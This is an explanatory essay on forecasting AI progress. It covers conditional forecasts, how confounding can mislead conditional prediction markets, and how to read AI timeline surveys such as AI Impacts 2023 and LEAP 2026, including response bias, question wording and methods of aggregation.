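A smaller study found an early sign that brought forecasts of AI progress much closer together. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by "effective compute", which multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the methods used, so doubling both would raise it fourfold. For the answer to be yes, effective compute would have to grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

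The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecasts. Both groups would have learned little from a high score on research tasks lasting a day, since many participants already expected one by 2027.

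These figures apply only if AI succeeds at the month-long projects. If it fails, the superforecasters' estimates should fall below 8%, and the gap could remain wide. The sample was tiny, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

Even when the experts and superforecasters agreed on faster progress, they disagreed about its consequences. The experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they supposed that progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap did not close.

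A larger study of the economy reached a similar result. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast American economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow.

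| Group | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' range of plausible growth outcomes widened under the rapid-progress scenario. If the experts had disagreed mainly about the speed of AI progress, specifying the scenario should have brought their forecasts closer together. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy comes mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it.

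The researchers checked whether each person's conditional forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast, and asked people to revise answers that were not. They paid participants for their time and for good explanations, but not for accuracy. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited (about 3%) completed the survey, so the results may have a selection effect. Giving more weight to groups of economists with lower response rates changed the results little, but this could not correct for opinions the researchers had not measured.

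The study is still useful for judging forecasters who have a stake in their predictions. A company leader who says that AI will transform the economy by 2035 is predicting both when the technology will arrive and how large its effect will be. A listener can assume the date is right and ask only about the size of the effect, and may find that most economists would still disagree with the leader.

### Conditional markets

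Traders can make conditional forecasts too. Suppose an exchange sells a contract that pays $1 if a milestone arrives by 2045. If the government does not double the field's funding next year, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money. Traders therefore only need to consider what would happen if funding doubled. Apart from the problems of long contracts described in the previous section, the price should be close to the chance of the milestone given a doubling. A second contract can cover the case in which funding does not double.

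The two prices can differ even when the funding has no effect, because the government may be more likely to fund promising fields. Suppose a field is equally likely to be promising or unpromising. The government doubles funding in 80% of promising cases and 20% of unpromising ones. The milestone arrives in 60% of promising cases and 10% of unpromising ones, whether or not funding is doubled. Out of 100 such fields, the results would be as follows:

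| Funding | Kind of field | Fields | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Promising | 40 | 24 |
| Doubled | Unpromising | 10 | 1 |
| Not doubled | Promising | 10 | 6 |
| Not doubled | Unpromising | 40 | 4 |

The milestone arrives in 25 of the 50 fields whose funding doubled and in 10 of the other 50, so the contracts should cost 50 cents and 20 cents, respectively. In this example, doubling the funding doesn't change the chance of success. The traders are still right to price the contracts differently, because a doubling is good evidence that officials saw promise in the field. But a minister might wrongly conclude from the prices that doubling the funding adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success.

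The gap can also mislead in the other direction, making helpful funding look harmful. Suppose that doubling a field's funding adds ten percentage points to its chance of success, but the government does this mainly to rescue struggling fields, doubling funding in 20% of promising cases and 80% of unpromising ones. The contract on doubling should then cost 30 cents and the other contract 50 cents.

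An early sign does not have to be a cause to help someone who only wants to know when the milestone will arrive, so McCaslin and colleagues allowed both causal and non-causal links in their trees. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend the money, and advocates can exploit it. A research group lobbying for more funding could quote the prices of 50 and 20 cents accurately and still mislead the minister.

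The group could also inflate the first price at little risk by bidding up the contract on doubling. If the government refuses the funding, the exchange refunds the group's bets, so the group can lose money on them only if it has already won the funding.

Forecasters may also be unsure which question they are answering. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants treated an event as evidence about the state of the world. Passing an AI safety law, for instance, might reduce danger but also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to need one. In a ten-minute exercise, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. In a more careful version of the question, the figure was 17%. The estimate without such incidents was about 23% in both versions, so the incidents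 were associated with higher risk in the short exercise and lower risk in the more careful one.

The Forecasting Research Institute says that concerned participants gave the lower figure mostly because such incidents could push society to take the danger seriously. The change from 37% to 17% suggests that hurried conditional forecasts can get even the direction wrong.

### Separating cause from clue

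One easy remedy is to make the condition more specific. If traders could bet separately on promising and unpromising fields, the price would be 60 cents for every promising field and 10 cents for every unpromising one whether or not funding doubled, so the funding would correctly appear useless. But this works only if the exchange can tell which fields are promising. If officials rely on confidential results when they decide, their decision will still reveal something the traders did not know.

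An organiser can also ask forecasters to imagine that the government had doubled the funding for a reason unrelated to the field's prospects. This is the right question for a minister, but the scenario will not happen, so nobody can score the answers against an outcome.

The most reliable remedy is to make the decision at random. If a coin toss decides whether funding doubles, half of the fields in each group will be promising, and both contracts should cost 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 cents. Any remaining gap would reflect what traders expect the funding to do. However, the government would be ignoring whatever it knows about the fields, so if funding did help promising ones, half of the extra money would still go to unpromising ones.

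A government could limit that drawback by leaving only 5% of its decisions to chance and having the exchange cancel all trades on the rest. A contract on doubling would then count only 2.5% of the time, because half of the random decisions would go the other way. A trader who found a price wrong by 10 cents could expect to earn a quarter of a cent per contract, and might wait until 2045 for it. A sponsor would have to offer about 40 times the usual subsidy to make up for the cancelled trades alone. Even a small chance of deciding by coin toss would be hard to defend to voters for a one-time decision, such as whether to halt the development of a technology.

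## How to read a survey of AI timelines

Many of the dates quoted for human-level AI come from surveys of experts. As Murphy and colleagues point out, much of this work has paid respondents the same amount whatever they answered, so readers have to judge how far off the dates could be. Two surveys make useful examples. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later wave about AI's benefits, so the spring wave is still the one to read for AGI dates.

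| | AI Impacts, 2023 | LEAP, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at six leading AI venues | Prominent experts in four fields, superforecasters and the public |
| Payment | $50, whatever the answer | Partly for accuracy |
| Milestone | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Most panellists agree that AGI exists |
| Main result | 50% chance by 2047 | 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median of 2050 |
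| Method of combining answers | Average of everyone's probabilities | Median answer |

### Who answered

For the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), AI Impacts looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of the six venues. About 18,500 invitations arrived, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation was vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 because a trial had shown that this raised the response rate.

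A 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large, but it could cause a big error. If the other 85% would have given dates ten years later on average than those who responded, the average for all the researchers would be 8.5 years later than the survey's.

An error that large seems unlikely. About 95% of respondents finished the survey, so at most about 5% quit after learning its topic. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

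Katja Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts on the survey's methods reports that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's name for machines that can do every task, sooner than other people did. Their lower response rate therefore made the survey's date slightly too late. If, for example, they were 40% of researchers and expected HLMI 20 years before everyone else, they would be 33.6% of respondents, and the average date would be about 1.3 years too late.

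AI Impacts' 2016 survey probably had the opposite error. Murphy and colleagues note that its respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and that such researchers tended to expect HLMI sooner.

LEAP's organisers chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, but only a small share took part. By late 2025, 96 of the 881 policy specialists on their lists had completed at least one survey (11%), as had 61 of 719 computer scientists and 66 of 773 economists (about 8.5% each), and 57 of 1,640 people in industry (3.5%). The organisers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had responded least, and their main conclusions did not change. But they could correct only for traits they had recorded, which did not include employees' private opinions of their company's timeline. LEAP is therefore least informative about people in industry, who have the most money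 at stake.

Letting people volunteer for a survey can produce very different dates. The volunteers in AI Digest's survey, described earlier, gave a median date of 2030, compared with 2047 in AI Impacts' survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* attributes part of the difference to AI Digest's milestone, which covered only cognitive tasks.

### What respondents gain from an answer

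AI Impacts told researchers that it would anonymise the results, so an answer could not help or harm anyone's career. One person also had little influence on the headline HLMI figure. It combined answers from 1,714 people, so a respondent who changed their probability for a given year from zero to 100% would have moved the average by 0.06 percentage points. Respondents therefore had little to gain from lying, but they also had little to gain from thinking hard. Murphy and colleagues add that people may use an unrewarded survey to express what they want to happen.

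The organisers have stakes too. Open Philanthropy, which has funded much work on AI's dangers, helped pay for both surveys. A sponsor's wishes could affect which questions get asked or which result appears first. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please any one sponsor, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. AI Impacts published its questions and anonymised data, so readers can check the work themselves.

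LEAP pays for accuracy with proper scoring rules, and its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The organisers have to know who made each forecast in order to pay them. The payment is an incentive for questions that settle within a year or two, but a reward due in 2050 is worth only about 2% of its face value today, on the assumptions used earlier for *w*. The organisers have also committed to only three years of surveys. For the AGI date, LEAP therefore depends on the panellists' honesty and diligence almost as much as AI Impacts does.

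### The same question in different words

AI Impacts tested how much wording matters by randomly giving respondents different versions of its questions. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years. Some respondents answered questions about machines that could do every task, and others about machines that could do every occupation ("full automation of labor" in the survey).

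Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers.

| What respondents had to estimate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The wording of the question changed the answers. People asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 50% chance of arriving said 20. People asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% only within 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to everyone's answers, the wait for HLMI was 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second.

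The gap between tasks and occupations is stranger, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too, or would be close to it. Yet in the combined forecasts, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation had a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about a particular difficult job may have made full automation seem further away. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

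Respondents received the different versions at random, so different motives cannot explain these gaps. Nobody has measured how many years incentives shift AI timelines, but the gaps are a useful standard of comparison. In the earlier invented example, a researcher under fairly strong pressure shaded her forecast towards her colleagues', and her answers in a university and in a company were 15 years apart. That is still less than the 17-year difference between asking for years and asking for chances. When two surveys disagree by 15 years, a reader should compare the questions before suspecting anyone's motives.

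Differences in wording also let people who quote a survey choose between dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both. Some writers may have chosen it because it is more dramatic, but it also comes first in the survey paper's abstract.

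### How the answers become one date

Averaging respondents' dates would be useless, because some respondents think a milestone will never happen. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the average estimate of the time until full automation reached a 50% chance was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

AI Impacts averaged the probabilities that people gave for each year, rather than taking the median. Suppose five experts put the chance of a milestone arriving by 2050 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The average is about 32%, but the median is 5%. For 2090 they say 10%, 40%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the average is about 69% and the median is 95%. Averaging therefore puts more probability on very early and very late dates than taking the median does, which makes the group look less sure that the milestone will arrive in the years between.

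Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data, combining the two questions with equal weight and using medians.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle figure for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. The combined analysis uses the same survey answers but puts the 50% date at 2073, 26 years later than the headline figure of 2047. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that the two questions belong together and has very little confidence that medians are better than averages. The table shows how much a headline date can depend on the analyst's choices, but it does not establish 2073 as the corrected date.

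How far the experts disagreed also matters. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band that AI Impacts drew around its average curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how much the experts disagreed. It shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as ever.

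### Groups with different stakes

Superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI, gave earlier dates than experts in the field on two questions from the Forecasting Research Institute. If stakes in AI pushed dates earlier, we would expect the reverse. For AGI, the median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. For AI completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, the medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

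This is weak evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate how soon AGI will come, because three years is a small gap for such an uncertain date. LEAP's experts also include academics and economists who might prefer to sound cautious, and their later dates could offset earlier dates from people in industry.

Murphy and colleagues looked for such differences in the first three waves and found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant gaps. But a panel this small could miss a substantial difference. If two groups of 60 people gave AGI dates with a standard deviation of 20 years in each group, their average dates would have to differ by about seven years to meet the usual standard of significance. Those waves also asked mostly about nearer outcomes, such as benchmark scores and electricity use, on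 which a company's employees have less reason to slant their answers.

When two groups' forecasts differ, a difference in stakes is only one possible reason. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences and compete for similar jobs, so it is hard to see what the first group would gain from predicting an earlier date.

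The gap between experts and the public has changed direction. In the late 2010s, the public expected AI sooner than experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey in which Americans gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. It also cites a study by Walsh in which the median date was 2039 for non-experts and 2061 for experts. LEAP's experts now expect faster progress than the public on most questions. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless answers from the public could explain this, and found that the more accurate forecasters among the public did not consistently expect faster or slower progress than the less accurate ones.

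These surveys used different questions and samples, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks. AI researchers had careers and grants to protect in both periods, so a change in what each group knew explains the reversal more easily than a change in incentives. Researchers saw recent progress firsthand, while many members of the public may have based their earlier answers on films and headlines.

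A better test of whether stakes affect forecasts would follow people who change jobs. If academics gave earlier dates after joining AI companies and later ones again after leaving, that would suggest the employer influenced their forecasts. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly and records where they work, so its data could eventually be used for this test, although few of its panellists may change jobs.

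### What revisions show

A forecaster who expects to predict an earlier date next year should predict an earlier date now. Her revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and if they keep going in the same direction, her earlier answers were probably wrong. This holds whether she was slanting her forecasts or had misjudged the technology, so a reader can use revisions to judge forecasts without knowing anyone's motives.

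The median forecast can move later without any bias. Each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, which pushes the median of the remaining dates later even if nothing surprising happens. If the median moves earlier, something else has more than offset this effect.

AI researchers' predicted dates have moved both earlier and later over the long run. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was between 2040 and 2050. In the AI Impacts surveys, the HLMI date was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, while the date for full automation went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. The 2023 survey's HLMI date was therefore back in the range that Müller and Bostrom had found a decade earlier.

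The most striking of these changes is the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, which took only 14 months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but they do not explain the shift, because researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had their dates move earlier and 11 later, with an average change of only one year.

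Researchers may have moved their HLMI dates because they learned something, or because ChatGPT made early dates respectable. Anonymity makes the second explanation less likely, though people can also sincerely adopt their colleagues' opinions. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

Other forecasts have mostly moved earlier since 2022. Grace and colleagues note that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Exceptions include the *AI 2027* forecasters, who moved their medians later during 2025.

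LEAP can compare the same people's answers over time, so a change in the sample can't explain a change in the results. It has not yet repeated its AGI question, but it has twice asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
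|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

All three groups raised their forecasts, and superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between them. This suggests that the superforecasters had started too low. But LEAP publishes its results, so they may also have moved towards the experts because they had seen the experts' answers. About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. One revision is also too few to establish a pattern.

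### A worked reading of LEAP's 2050

The median expert's date of 2050 for AGI applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, so reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 puts the date about seven years too early. This calculation is approximate because it treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given them.

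The milestone is also demanding. Under the definition given earlier, an AI that mastered every mainly non-physical occupation except judging would not qualify. Most panellists also have to agree that an AI meets the definition, and nobody knows whether the panel will still exist by then or who will be on it. AI could transform most office work years before both conditions were met.

The next step is to widen the range. LEAP asked respondents for years, and in AI Impacts' experiment, people asked for years gave waits half as long as people asked for probabilities. Nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth. If the true wait is the geometric mean of the two, each wording is off by a factor of about 1.4. A cautious reader can divide the wait until the early date by 1.4 and multiply the wait until the late date by the same factor.

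| Overall chance | LEAP's experts | Widened range |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2039 | 2035 |
| 50% | about 2057 | about 2057 |
| 80% | 2100 | about 2130 |

The factor is crude, and someone else could defend a larger or smaller one. The early end of the range, which matters most for decisions made now, moves from 13 years away to 9.

Moving the middle estimate earlier or later requires evidence that the experts are wrong in a particular direction. A motive is not enough evidence, because panellists have reasons to give dates that are too early and reasons to give dates that are too late. A good record of predicting benchmarks is not enough either. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody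 has a track record on AGI itself.

Some evidence already points to an earlier date. Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests, and LEAP's panellists answered in the spring, before the AI proofs of September and November 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. How much earlier the date should be depends on how much of the remaining work resembles the work that experts have misjudged. Suppose AI will do that kind of work in half the time they expect. If such work takes up the whole wait of about 31 years, the middle forecast moves from 2057 to 2042. If it takes up half the wait, the forecast moves to about 2050, and if it takes up none, the forecast stays at 2057.

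Results from ordinary occupations would help settle that share. If AI soon matched strong professionals in jobs where success is hard to score automatically, such as management or teaching, a reader would have good reason to use the earlier dates. If it kept improving at mathematics and programming but stalled in those jobs, 2057 or later would be easier to defend. LEAP's organisers plan to start repeating old questions in the panel's second year. If they ask the same people for an AGI date several more times and the answer moves earlier each time, the 2050 date given in spring 2026 was probably too late.
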